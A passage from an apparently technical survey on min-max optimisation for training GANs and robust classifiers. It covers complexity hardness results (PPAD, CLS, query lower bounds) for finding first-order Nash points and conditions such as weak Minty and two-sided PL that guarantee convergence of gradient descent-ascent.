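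The same loop appears when a single player maximises φ on the cube. Projected gradient ascent with small steps still raises φ every time it moves, so the barrier does not mean that training must cycle or fail to reach a solution. It does rule out proofs that use a continuous score that is zero exactly on the solution set and falls at every step elsewhere, because on a bounded, closed space such a score would imply uniform attraction. This restriction applies to projected GDA and to extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, provided that any stored information returns to a fixed state at a solution and the space of stored information has no holes.

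The theorem has several exemptions:

- Randomised and discontinuous rules do not satisfy its assumptions.
- A rule may converge to one selected solution instead of attracting the space uniformly to the whole set.
- A rule may keep moving along the solution set instead of leaving every solution fixed.
- A method with memory may converge to a larger set of positions and stored values that has no hole, even if the positions alone form a loop.

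The barrier also arises only if the payoff has some curvature, since a linear payoff on a box always gives a solution set without holes. The barrier does not depend on computing power, so it would remain even if every first-order Nash point were easy to compute.

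## How hard equilibria are to find: complexity and query lower bounds

The proof that every smooth game on a box has a first-order Nash point gives no practical way to find one. Several papers from 2026 show that finding even an approximate one can be infeasible.

### The search problem and a benchmark

Suppose each player chooses d numbers between 0 and 1. An *ε-approximate first-order Nash point* satisfies the usual first-order conditions to within a tolerance ε:

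∇_x f(x*, y*)·(x − x*) ≥ −ε and ∇_y f(x*, y*)·(y − y*) ≤ ε for every allowed x and y.

The results below assume limits on the size of f and on how fast f and its gradient change. An algorithm counts as efficient if its work grows at most polynomially in d and 1/ε.

Ordinary minimisation meets this standard easily. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a gradient descent step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2L. While the gradient is longer than ε, each step lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2L). If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and L = 1, there can be at most 2/ε² such steps, or 20,000 for ε = 0.01, whatever the dimension. On a box, projected gradient descent also needs O(1/ε²) *queries*, which are evaluations of the function and its gradient at a chosen point.

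Games that are nonconvex in x but concave in y also have algorithms that are polynomial in d and 1/ε, because the maximising player's best reply is easy to compute. When f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, the argument used for minimisation no longer applies, because no quantity is guaranteed to decrease at every step.

### PPAD and CLS

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving that a fast algorithm for it would also quickly solve another problem they believe to be hard. NP-complete problems are a poor choice for that second problem here, because they involve deciding whether a solution exists, and a first-order Nash point always exists.

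The class PPAD is a better match. Its central problem, *End-of-the-Line*, uses a directed graph of 2^N nodes, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The graph therefore consists of paths, cycles and isolated nodes. It is too large to write down, but two small circuits compute the node before and the node after any given one. The solver is given the start of one path and must find any other end of a path, which must exist because every path has two ends. Following the arrows from the known start leads to the other end of that path, but this can take nearly 2^N steps, or about 10³⁰ for N = 100.

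PPAD consists of the search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line, including the computation of Nash equilibria in finite games. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, and *PPAD-complete* if it also belongs to PPAD. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and the assumption that none exists is written PPAD ≠ P.

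Minimisation has extra structure because the loss falls at every step, and a smaller class, CLS, captures this. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, describe the central problem of CLS as End-of-the-Line with a potential, a number attached to each node that rises along every arrow, so the graph has no cycles. Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that CLS is exactly the overlap between PPAD and PLS, the class of local search problems, and that finding a stationary point of a loss is CLS-complete when the required precision is exponentially fine. At coarser precisions such as ε = 1/d, minimisation is easy, but the min-max problem can already be hard.

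### When the constraints carry the hardness

In 2020 Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate first-order Nash point belongs to PPAD. They also proved that it is PPAD-hard, but only for problems where the players share a *joint constraint*, such as a requirement that x and y stay close together.

Later proofs show what the joint constraint contributes. They start from a *variational inequality*, which asks for a point z in the box with

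F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every z′ in the box.

This problem is PPAD-hard even when F is linear. Now consider the game f = F(x)·(x − y), where

∇_x f = F(x) + J_F(x)ᵀ(x − y) and ∇_y f = −F(x),

and J_F is the Jacobian of F. If a constraint keeps x close to y, the term with J_F is negligible, and the first-order conditions reduce to the variational inequality. Without the constraint, f is linear in y, and polynomial algorithms apply. Two networks in training have no joint constraint of this kind, so the theorem did not settle how hard their games are.

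*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* made partial progress in 2025 by showing that, in an antisymmetric game, finding a first-order Nash point where both players make the same choice is PPAD-complete, even if f is quadratic and the players have separate constraints. If both players start at the same place and follow the same deterministic rule, they move together, so they can only converge to a point of this kind. Therefore, unless PPAD = P, no rule that treats the players alike, including simultaneous GDA with equal learning rates, can converge quickly in every such game. A method that treats them differently could look for points where their choices differ, but such points may not exist, and deciding whether they do is NP-hard.

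### How the proof for separate constraints works

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even without the joint constraint, when each variable need only lie between 0 and 1. Their result holds even if 1/ε and the bounds on f and its derivatives grow only polynomially with d. The problem is also in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete.

Earlier hardness proofs for other kinds of games relied on one player imitating the other. Take a function F whose fixed points are hard to find. One player chooses x to minimise its distance from F(y), and the other chooses y to minimise its distance from x. At equilibrium x = F(y) and y = x, so x is a fixed point of F. This construction fails in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by moving closer to the other, the other gains by moving away.

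Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead use the distance between the players to store information. They start from *PureCircuit*, a PPAD-complete problem about circuits that may contain loops. Each node takes the value 0, 1 or "undetermined", and the task is to satisfy every gate. There are two kinds of gate:

- A NOR gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1.
- A PURIFY gate copies a definite input to two outputs. If the input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

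For example, suppose a PURIFY gate copies u to v and w, and a NOR gate computes u from v and w. Then u can be neither 0 nor 1, because the gates would force it to take the opposite value. One solution is v = 0 with u and w undetermined, because the NOR gate then places no condition on u.

In the game, each node q has its own block of variables, x^q and y^q. The node's value is 1 if the squared distance between them is large, 0 if it is small, and undetermined in a narrow band in between. A smooth function of the distances at the gate's inputs gives a signal s_q, the value that q ought to have. The players must therefore end up far apart when s_q = 1 and close together when s_q = 0. With x minimising, the payoff has the form

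f = Σ_q [ s_q H_q + M‖x^q − y^q‖² ], where H_q = (Dx^q + c)·(x^q − y^q).

The matrix D and vector c define a second PPAD-hard problem, the linear variational inequality with F(z) = Dz + c.

If s_q = 0, the variables at q affect f only through their squared distance, so this is the pursuit game again. The sign of the coefficient determines which player pursues. At the game's first-order Nash points, the distance is zero, as the circuit requires.

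If s_q = 1, the term H_q must keep the players' strategies apart. No payoff can guarantee this, because Brouwer's theorem implies that any smooth payoff that vanishes whenever x = y has a first-order Nash point with x = y. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore make these points hard to find. If x^q and y^q nearly coincide, the gradient in x^q is close to Dx^q + c, so the first-order condition implies that x^q approximately solves the variational inequality.

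A game with one variable per player illustrates the two cases. Let F(z) = ½ − z, so that

f = (½ − x)(x − y) on [0, 1] × [0, 1].

This game has five first-order Nash points. At three of them, (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1), both players choose the same value, and these three values are exactly the solutions of the variational inequality. At the other two, (¼, 0) and (¾, 1), the players' values differ by ¼.

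The remaining difficulty is interference between gates. The distance at q also affects every gate that takes q as an input, which adds an unknown amount Δ_q to the coefficient of the squared distance at q. A large Δ_q turns the game at q into a pursuit and pulls the players together when s_q = 1.

The proof handles this with n copies of the variables at each node. Copy i has its own coefficient M_i, which makes its total coefficient M_i + Δ_q. The M_i are evenly spaced from a large negative number to a large positive one, so some copies have a total close to zero as long as Δ_q lies well within the range of the M_i. In those copies the interference nearly cancels, and H_q determines what the players do.

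Adding copies widens the range, but it could also increase Δ_q, since the interference comes from terms that sum over all the copies at other nodes. Bernasconi and Castiglioni show that the range grows faster. At an approximate first-order Nash point, the distance between the players in copy i is at most roughly a constant divided by |M_i + Δ_q|. Because the M_i are evenly spaced, these bounds add up to a harmonic series, so Δ_q grows no faster than log n. The range grows in proportion to n, so polynomially many copies are enough.

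Every solution of the game then solves one of the two hard problems. At any approximate first-order Nash point, either x^q solves the variational inequality in some copy at some node, or the players are far apart wherever s_q = 1 and close together wherever s_q = 0. In the second case, the distances between the players give a valid solution to the circuit. Both problems encode the same instance of End-of-the-Line, so a solution to either one solves that instance.

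### Exponentially many queries

PPAD-hardness concerns algorithms that can inspect the formula for f. Gradient training makes little use of the formula beyond evaluating gradients at one point after another, so the number of queries measures more directly how much computation it needs.

In May 2026 Bernasconi and colleagues proved that any algorithm limited to queries needs a number of queries exponential in d, even when 1/ε grows only polynomially with d. Exponential here means at least 2^(d^c), up to constants, for some fixed c > 0. The theorem allows unlimited computation between queries, so it would hold even if P = NP. Access to second derivatives would not help much, since an algorithm can estimate them from differences between nearby gradients.

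The bound comes from a 1989 theorem by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis on the number of evaluations needed to find a Brouwer fixed point. The February proof could not transfer this bound, because an algorithm can read an entire PureCircuit instance and solve it without any queries. Bernasconi and colleagues added an *oracle gate*, whose output is a hidden function of its input bits. The gate must be correct only when every input is definitely 0 or 1. Solving such a circuit with V nodes takes at least 2^(c·V^(1/3)) evaluations of the hidden function, for some constant c > 0.

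They then extended the hidden function smoothly from bits to all numbers between 0 and 1, so that computing the extension and its gradient at any point takes at most one evaluation of the original. A query to f therefore reveals very little about the hidden function. The linear variational inequality is also fully visible, so they replaced it with a hidden Brouwer function.

Some fixed-point problems can be solved with far fewer queries. In 2024 Chen, Li and Yannakakis found a method for contraction maps that uses only polynomially many queries, although it needs a lot of computation between queries. The May theorem rules out any polynomial-query method for min-max problems.

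### Quadratic games and teams

The functions in these proofs are complicated, but the problem can also be hard for simple ones. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) shows that it remains PPAD-hard when f is a polynomial of degree 2, no variable is squared, and each variable appears in at most three terms. Degree 2 is the lowest degree at which the problem is hard, since linear polynomials are easy.

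The proof replaces the smooth functions in the circuit with extra variables and terms of very different sizes. The largest terms determine the values of their variables first, and the smaller terms are too small to change those values much. This gives a cubic polynomial. The proof then adds more variables to replace each cubic term with quadratic terms that have nearly the same slope.

No exponential query lower bound can match the quadratic result. The gradient of a quadratic function of 2d variables is linear plus a constant, so 2d + 1 gradient evaluations are enough to reconstruct it completely, and any remaining difficulty is computational.

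Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved the quadratic result in the same month while studying games between teams. Members of a team share a payoff but randomise independently. When each side has one player, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium between a team and a single opponent is CLS-complete at exponentially fine precision. With two players on each side, the problem is PPAD-complete even at precisions that shrink only polynomially with the size of the game.

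Team games differ from ordinary two-player games because team members randomise independently. If a whole team could draw its actions from one shared distribution, its expected payoff would be linear in that distribution, and the team would act as a single player. When each member has a separate distribution, the expected payoff contains products of these distributions and is no longer convex or concave in the team's choices. Anagnostides and colleagues give adversarial learning with several classifiers or attackers as an example of a team game.

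### One variable per player

The exponential bounds hold only when there are many variables. In October 2026 Kalavasis and colleagues studied the smallest possible case, where each player chooses one number between 0 and 1.

Minimising a function of one variable on [0, 1] to first order is easy. If the slope at 0 is not negative, 0 is a solution, and if the slope at 1 is not positive, 1 is a solution. Otherwise the slope changes from negative to positive somewhere in between, and repeatedly halving the interval locates the change. Making ε a hundred times smaller takes only about seven more queries.

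The game has no comparable shortcut. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, where ε limits how far a projected gradient step moves the players. Making ε a hundred times smaller therefore multiplies the bound by ten. The bound does not rule out randomised algorithms that need fewer queries.

They also proved that the problem is CLS-hard for algorithms that can inspect f. No such algorithm can therefore run in time polynomial in the number of digits of precision, unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time. Their proof lays out the paths of a potential-line graph on the square and encodes them in f, so that approximate first-order Nash points occur only near the ends of paths. They analyze the edges of the square separately, because projection could create unwanted solutions there.

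With so few variables, moderate precision remains feasible, because a grid search with spacing proportional to ε always succeeds and needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². No one has yet shown whether the one-variable game is also PPAD-hard.

### Which results depend on PPAD ≠ P

The results divide into those that assume a class of problems has no fast algorithm and those that assume nothing:

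| Date | Source | Game | Result | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Daskalakis and colleagues | joint constraints | no polynomial-time algorithm | PPAD ≠ P |
| 2020 | Daskalakis and colleagues | joint constraints | exponentially many queries | none |
| February 2026 | Bernasconi and Castiglioni | separate box for each player | no polynomial-time algorithm | PPAD ≠ P |
| May 2026 | Bernasconi and colleagues | separate box for each player | exponentially many queries | none |
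| June 2026 | Bernasconi and colleagues | quadratic f on a box | no polynomial-time algorithm | PPAD ≠ P |
| June 2026 | Anagnostides and colleagues | two teams of two | no polynomial-time algorithm | PPAD ≠ P |
| October 2026 | Kalavasis and colleagues | one variable per player | no algorithm polynomial in the digits of precision | some CLS problem has no fast algorithm |
| October 2026 | Kalavasis and colleagues | one variable per player | order of 1/√ε deterministic queries | none |

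PPAD ≠ P is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check, so if P = NP they would also be easy to find. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* discussed its prospects.

OpenAI did refute a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, in October 2026. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas with n variables, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n) times a polynomial, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog. This running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the algorithm does not make 3-SAT or the problems in PPAD easy.

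Some theorems about equilibria, though none of those in the table, rely on a version of this hypothesis for PPAD, which states that End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the refutation does not contradict this version. The new algorithm reduces the exponent only by a factor polynomial in log n, and the PPAD version already allows for that.

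Another AI result from the same autumn makes PPAD look harder. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs by an internal OpenAI model, includes a proof of the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. Earlier work had shown that this conjecture implies that, in certain games with many players, it is PPAD-hard even to find strategies at which most players, though not all, have little to gain by deviating.

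The main evidence for PPAD ≠ P comes from cryptography. In *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) list several separate sets of assumptions that each imply that PPAD is hard. These include assumptions about the Diffie–Hellman problem, repeated squaring, methods for hiding how a program works, and lattice problems such as learning with errors. PPAD is therefore hard if even one of these sets holds. Batziou and colleagues add that many of these arguments also apply to a subclass of CLS, so they support the hardness of the one-variable game too.

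### What worst-case hardness means for neural networks

These theorems rule out methods that work quickly on every game in a broad class, but a method could still work quickly on the games that arise in training. The proofs use circuits, hidden functions and polynomials whose coefficients encode a puzzle, and none uses the training loss of a GAN or a robust classifier. The February construction is also enormous, since its formula for the number of copies at each node includes a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

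Hard instances need not be rare. Several of the cryptographic arguments produce random instances of PPAD problems that are hard on average, and the reductions turn these into random games that are also hard on average. But these games are artificial, so their hardness does not show that typical training problems are hard.

In ordinary training, finding the global minimum of a smooth function is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent trains many networks well. Gradient descent is at least guaranteed to reach a stationary point in O(1/ε²) steps, but the May theorem rules out even this weaker guarantee for general games on a box.

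Bernasconi and Castiglioni present their result as a fundamental reason for the difficulty of training GANs. The result explains why nobody has found a general convergence guarantee, but not why a particular GAN fails. GDA also fails on f = xy, which is one of the easiest games to solve, so cycling is not a sign that a game is computationally hard.

The theorems also assume bounded variables, although network weights are usually unbounded. This matters because, as Kalavasis and colleagues note, the first-order conditions away from the boundary are the same as in minimisation. If the variables are unbounded and f is smooth and bounded below, the players can find an approximate first-order Nash point in O(1/ε²) steps by *both* descending f. For a quadratic f without constraints, the exact first-order Nash points are the solutions of a system of linear equations.

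These shortcuts find points of little use. In the original GAN, V is never above zero, so if its gradient changed at a bounded rate, both networks could raise V until the gradients were small. The generator would then be making its samples easier for the discriminator to recognise. When the domain has no boundaries, the practical question is how hard it is to find better points, such as local Nash equilibria or local minimax points.

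The hardness theorems only partly answer that question. On a box, every local Nash equilibrium is also a first-order Nash point, so no efficient method can return one for every game. But the hard games may have no local Nash equilibrium, and the theorems do not rule out a method that quickly finds one whenever one exists.

Some training problems do have boundaries, such as the attacker's limit on each pixel or the clipped discriminator weights of the original Wasserstein GAN. In both cases the other player's weights remain free, so neither game matches the theorems exactly. Weight decay on both players is another intermediate case. Joint descent no longer works as a shortcut, because f then has no lower bound and the maximising player's weights can grow forever, but the hardness theorems do not cover this case either.

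## Structural conditions that guarantee convergence from any start

The hardness theorems rule out a fast method for every smooth game, so a proof of convergence has to assume more about f. In general, the stronger the assumption, the better the guarantee and the worse the fit to neural networks. Write z = (x, y) for the position of both players and

F(z) = (∇_x f, −∇_y f),

so that GDA with equal learning rates moves z in the direction −F(z).

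### Convex-concave games

The strongest common assumption is that f curves upwards by at least μ > 0 in every x direction and downwards by at least μ in every y direction. The saddle point z* then satisfies F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ μ‖z − z*‖² for every z. Under the GDA flow, ½‖z − z*‖² changes at the rate −F(z)·(z − z*), so the distance to z* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt) from any start.

With finite steps, the convergence rate depends on the condition number κ = L/μ, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. Simultaneous GDA takes on the order of κ² steps to reduce the distance to the saddle point by a fixed factor. Near the saddle point, alternating GDA takes on the order of κ steps.

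If f is merely convex-concave, GDA can fail, as it does on f = xy. The extragradient and optimistic methods succeed there because they use gradients from more than one point. To see how, write the players' position as the complex number z = x + iy. The GDA velocity is then iz, at right angles to z, and a simultaneous step multiplies z by 1 + ih, whose modulus exceeds 1. The extragradient method takes a trial step to (1 + ih)z, measures the velocity there, and applies it from z. This multiplies z by

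1 + ih(1 + ih) = 1 − h² + ih.

The new term, −h², pulls the players straight towards the equilibrium. It appears because the velocity at the trial point has already turned towards it. For h below 1, this pull is stronger than the outward drift, so the players spiral in.

Optimistic GDA gets the same effect from the previous gradient:

z_new = z + ihz + ih(z − z_previous).

The last move was roughly ihz, so the last term is roughly −h²z. The method needs only one new gradient per step, which makes it cheaper:

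| Method on f = xy | Gradients per step | Converges for | Gradients to halve the distance at h = 0.1 | At the best h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 | no h | never | never |
| Extragradient | 2 | h < 1 | about 280 | about 10 (h = 0.71) |
| Optimistic GDA | 1 | h < 0.58 | about 137 | about 2 (h = 0.5) |

Mourrat credits Korpelevich (1976) with proving that the extragradient method finds a saddle point of any convex-concave game that has one. For networks, a guarantee is useful if it applies to the *last iterate*, meaning the players' final parameters, rather than to an average over iterates. *Extragradient Method*, cited in *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022), established that the squared gradient at the last iterate shrinks at a rate of 1/t after t steps.

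Anchored GDA achieves the same rate with one gradient per step. It adds a pull towards the starting point z₀:

z_new = z − α_t F(z) + β_t (z₀ − z).

Ryu and colleagues had proved in 2019 that its squared gradient shrinks like 1/t^(2−2p) for p strictly between ½ and 1, which is slower than 1/t. In April 2026 Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, proved the full 1/t rate for

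α_t = 1/(L√(t + γ)) and β_t = γ/(t + γ), with γ ≥ 2.

An AI agent at Google DeepMind discovered the proof autonomously and wrote it in Lean. The proof first shows that the pull keeps the players within √12 times their initial distance from the saddle point. It then shows that the distance between consecutive positions shrinks like 1/t. Rearranging the update rule gives

F(z_t) = [(z_t − z_{t+1}) + β_t(z₀ − z_t)]/α_t.

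Both terms in the bracket shrink like 1/t, while α_t shrinks like 1/√t, so the gradient shrinks like 1/√t and its square like 1/t.

On f = xy with γ = 2, the players' distance from the equilibrium approaches 2/√t times its starting value. Reducing it to 1 per cent of that value therefore takes about 40,000 steps, compared with about 930 for the extragradient method with h = 0.1. Without the anchor, the same shrinking steps would increase the distance in proportion to √t. Surina and colleagues consider anchoring most useful when gradients are noisy, since the extragradient and optimistic methods can then be unstable, but their theorem assumes exact gradients.

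These guarantees cover a Wasserstein GAN whose two players are linear, but not deep networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights.

### When only the maximising player's problem is easy

Sometimes f is concave in y but not convex in x. A GAN with the original objective has this form if its discriminator trains only its last layer. Finding a Nash equilibrium can still be intractable, or there may be none, so theorists usually look for a stationary point of the worst-case loss

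Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

When Φ is smooth, small changes in x at such a point do not improve the worst case to first order. For example, x = 0 is such a point for f = −x² + 5xy − y², although the game has no Nash equilibrium.

The usual method is GDA with a large timescale ratio τ, which makes x approximately descend Φ. If f is strongly concave in y with curvature at least μ, a rough calculation suggests that τ must be about κ². When x moves by a small amount, the best reply moves by at most κ times as much. With steps of 1/L, y closes at least about 1/κ of its remaining gap per step, so its lag can grow to about κ² times the size of one x step. This lag distorts x's gradient unless x's steps are shorter than y's by about the same factor.

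*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) proved that a general guarantee requires a ratio of this order. If τ grows more slowly than κ², GDA can fail to find a stationary point of Φ even with exact gradients. The theorem covers *nonconvex-PL* games, where the maximising player's problem need only satisfy the PL condition, which requires the squared norm of that player's gradient to be at least 2μ times the gap between the current payoff and the best achievable one.

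With the best fixed ratio and steps that never grow, GDA needs on the order of

κ²/ε² + κ⁴s²/ε⁴

steps to bring the gradient of Φ down to ε, where s² is the variance of the gradient noise. (This omits factors for L and the initial loss.) One of Ha's hard examples contains a long corridor with a constant slope, which x crosses slowly if its steps are small. Another part of the example lets noise in y accumulate as a lasting error in x.

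Smoothed-AGDA, which keeps x close to a slowly moving average of its past positions, reduces the two terms to about κ/ε² and κ²s²/ε⁴. For κ = 100, it needs roughly 100 times fewer steps than GDA when gradients are exact and 10,000 times fewer when noise dominates.

In a GAN, a stationary point of Φ is a generator that small weight changes cannot improve to first order against the best discriminator, but it may still match the data poorly. This theory generally does not cover adversarial training of deep networks, because the loss need not be concave in the attacker's perturbation or satisfy a PL condition.

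### The weak Minty condition

The *Minty condition* makes no direct assumption about curvature. It asks for a single point z* with

F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z,

so the GDA flow never moves away from z*. Cai and Zheng (2022), in *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, note that it covers every quasiconvex-concave and starconvex-concave game, two classes that include some nonconvex losses.

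Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, introduced a weaker version. *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) writes this *weak Minty condition* as

F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ ρ‖F(z)‖² for every z, with ρ < 0.

GDA may now move away from z*, but the squared gradient limits how quickly. Diakonikolas and colleagues proposed EG+, a generalised extragradient method that can take a long trial step followed by a shorter actual step. The smallest gradient size among the first t points shrinks like 1/√t. In 2022 Pethick and colleagues extended the method to constrained games, with the same rate.

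A quadratic game shows why the long trial step matters:

f = −0.05x² + xy + 0.05y².

Here F(z)·z = −0.1‖z‖² and ‖F(z)‖² = 1.01‖z‖², so the origin satisfies the condition with ρ ≈ −0.099. GDA spirals outwards at every step size. But if the trial step is longer than about 0.101, a small enough actual step brings the players inwards. With a trial step of 0.5 and an actual step of 0.1, their distance from the origin halves about every 21 steps.

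This is a problem when gradients are noisy, because the usual remedy is to shrink all the steps so that the noise averages out, and the trial step can't shrink below its threshold. In *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*, Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023) keep the trial step fixed and shrink only the actual step. They proved that this method converges with probability 1. Earlier methods instead averaged over ever larger batches of data.

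In quadratic games of the same form, trial steps of at most 1/L also require ρ > −1/(2L) to work. If ρ is lower, the outward push is too strong for the look-ahead to counteract.

The point z* also need not be a good solution. In the example, the origin is the worst local choice for both players. The earlier game with a spurious cycle, f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), satisfies the condition at its origin too, with ρ = −ε, although the origin is a bad point for the maximising player.

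The weak Minty condition is also hard to reconcile with neural networks. It fails if F vanishes at any second point w where its Jacobian is invertible. Near w, F takes every direction, so F(z)·(z − z*) is negative at some points, and its size there shrinks only in proportion to the distance from w. The allowance ρ‖F(z)‖² shrinks with the square of that distance, so close to w it is too small to offset the negative values. Swapping two hidden units in a network gives different weights that compute the same function, so equilibria usually come in several copies. If the Jacobian is invertible at those copies, the condition cannot hold over the whole weight space.

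### The two-sided PL condition

The two-sided PL condition applies the PL inequality to both players. For every x and y,

‖∇_x f‖² ≥ 2μ_x [f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)],

‖∇_y f‖² ≥ 2μ_y [max over y′ of f(x, y′) − f(x, y)].

If both gradients vanish, both brackets must be zero, so every stationary point is a global Nash equilibrium. This rules out the bad stationary points that can occur under the weak Minty condition.

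The two-sided PL condition does not require convexity. For example, x² + 3 sin² x satisfies the PL inequality although it curves downwards in places. But adding −3x creates a local maximum, where the inequality fails. In a game with an xy term, the opponent's choice of y adds a linear term of this kind. The two-sided condition must hold for every choice the opponent can make, so it is much stronger than requiring each player's own loss terms to satisfy the PL inequality.

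Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, proved that alternating GDA converges from any start under this condition. The convergence is linear, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The step sizes are

μ_y²/(18L³) for x and 1/L for y,

which gives a timescale ratio of 18(L/μ_y)².

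The proof tracks the potential

P = [Φ(x) − f*] + λ[Φ(x) − f(x, y)],

where f* is the equilibrium value and λ is a positive constant. The first bracket measures how far x's worst-case loss is above the equilibrium value, and the second measures how far y is from its best reply. Each ascent step reduces the second bracket. Each descent step tends to reduce the first but can increase the second. Because x moves slowly, the reductions outweigh the increases, and P shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − μ_xμ_y²/(36L³) per step.

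The guaranteed convergence can be very slow. If L is ten times both μ_x and μ_y, the maximising player's steps are 1,800 times as long as the minimising player's, and the bound on P takes about 25,000 steps to halve. *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Doan, 2021) proves exponential convergence for the corresponding two-timescale flow.

### Mourrat's counterexample

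Mourrat found that the unequal speeds cannot simply be dropped. The counterexample is a smooth function on the square [−1, 1]² that satisfies the two-sided PL condition and has one stationary point, a saddle at the origin. With equal speeds (τ = 1), its GDA flow is nevertheless periodic from an open set of starting points.

Up to a change of scale, the function near the origin is

f = (γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y², with γ ≈ 0.253,

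so players who start there spiral in. Farther out, Mourrat bends the level lines of f until the flow conserves

|x + αy|⁴ + |y − αx|⁴, with α = √2 − 1.

The curves on which this quantity is constant are rounded squares around the origin, and the players follow them forever.

The PL condition still holds after the bending because, for one variable on a bounded interval, it only requires that a non-constant function curve upwards wherever its slope is zero. Mourrat keeps the points where ∂f/∂x = 0 on one straight line through the origin and those where ∂f/∂y = 0 on another, with the required curvature on each. Each player therefore has a clear direction of improvement, but following both directions at once can still lead around the saddle.

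Strong convexity in x doesn't prevent the cycle either. Mourrat replaces f with

e^(βf)/β for a large constant β.

This multiplies both gradients by the same positive factor, so the players follow the same closed curves at a different speed. The second derivative in x becomes

[f_xx + β(∂f/∂x)²] e^(βf),

which is positive everywhere once β is large. The same change works against concavity in y, so it cannot produce a strongly convex-concave game, where the flow would have to converge.

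As shown earlier, the saddle still attracts nearby players. Mourrat's proof covers only the flow, though Mourrat expects the result to extend to finite steps.

The example does not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because the two use different timescale ratios. Near the origin of Mourrat's function, L is already at least four times μ_y, so the theorem would use a ratio of at least about 300. Alternating updates alone would not explain the difference, because with very small steps and equal learning rates, alternating GDA follows the same flow as simultaneous GDA and would stay close to the cycle for a long time.

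The zero-sum assumption matters too. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, extended the PL condition to any number of players with separate losses. Stationary points are still Nash equilibria, but their quality can differ. For example, suppose that both players minimise

(x − 1)²(y + 1)² + (x + 1)²(y − 1)².

The game has equilibria at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the loss is 0, and at (0, 0), where it is 2. Chao and Etesami also found that the condition no longer guarantees a particular rate of convergence. This is relevant to the non-saturating GAN, which is not zero-sum.

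### Hidden convexity and very wide networks

Neural networks are unlikely to satisfy a two-sided PL condition everywhere, but some may satisfy it near their initial weights. The argument uses *hidden convexity*. Suppose

f(x, y) = K(p(x), q(y)),

where p(x) and q(y) list the networks' outputs on the training data, and K is convex in p and concave in q. As the hidden bilinear games showed, this alone can lead to endless recurrence. If K is strongly convex in p with constant μ, however, the chain rule gives

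‖∇_x f‖² = ‖Jᵀ∇_p K‖² ≥ σ²‖∇_p K‖² ≥ 2μσ²[f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)].

J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and σ is its smallest singular value. The PL constant is therefore μσ², and the same argument applies to y.

For σ to be positive, a network must have at least as many weights as outputs on the training data, and every combination of those outputs must respond to some change in the weights. If p is a single sigmoid, its slope at x = 10 is about 0.000045, so σ² is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the guarantee is practically useless there.

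Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, tried to ensure that σ stays large throughout training. They considered games of the form

K = I₁(p) + pᵀAq − I₃(q),

where I₁ and I₃ are smooth and strongly convex and A is a fixed matrix. The gradients of I₁ and I₃ may grow at most linearly with the outputs. Squared error satisfies these assumptions, and cross-entropy does once it has a quadratic penalty on the outputs.

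In the theorem, each player is a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and random Gaussian initial weights. The smoothness requirement rules out ReLU, and the proof also excludes odd functions such as tanh. If the game has a saddle point and each hidden layer has on the order of μ²n³/d units, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input features, then alternating GDA converges to a saddle point exponentially fast with high probability.

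The proof has four steps:

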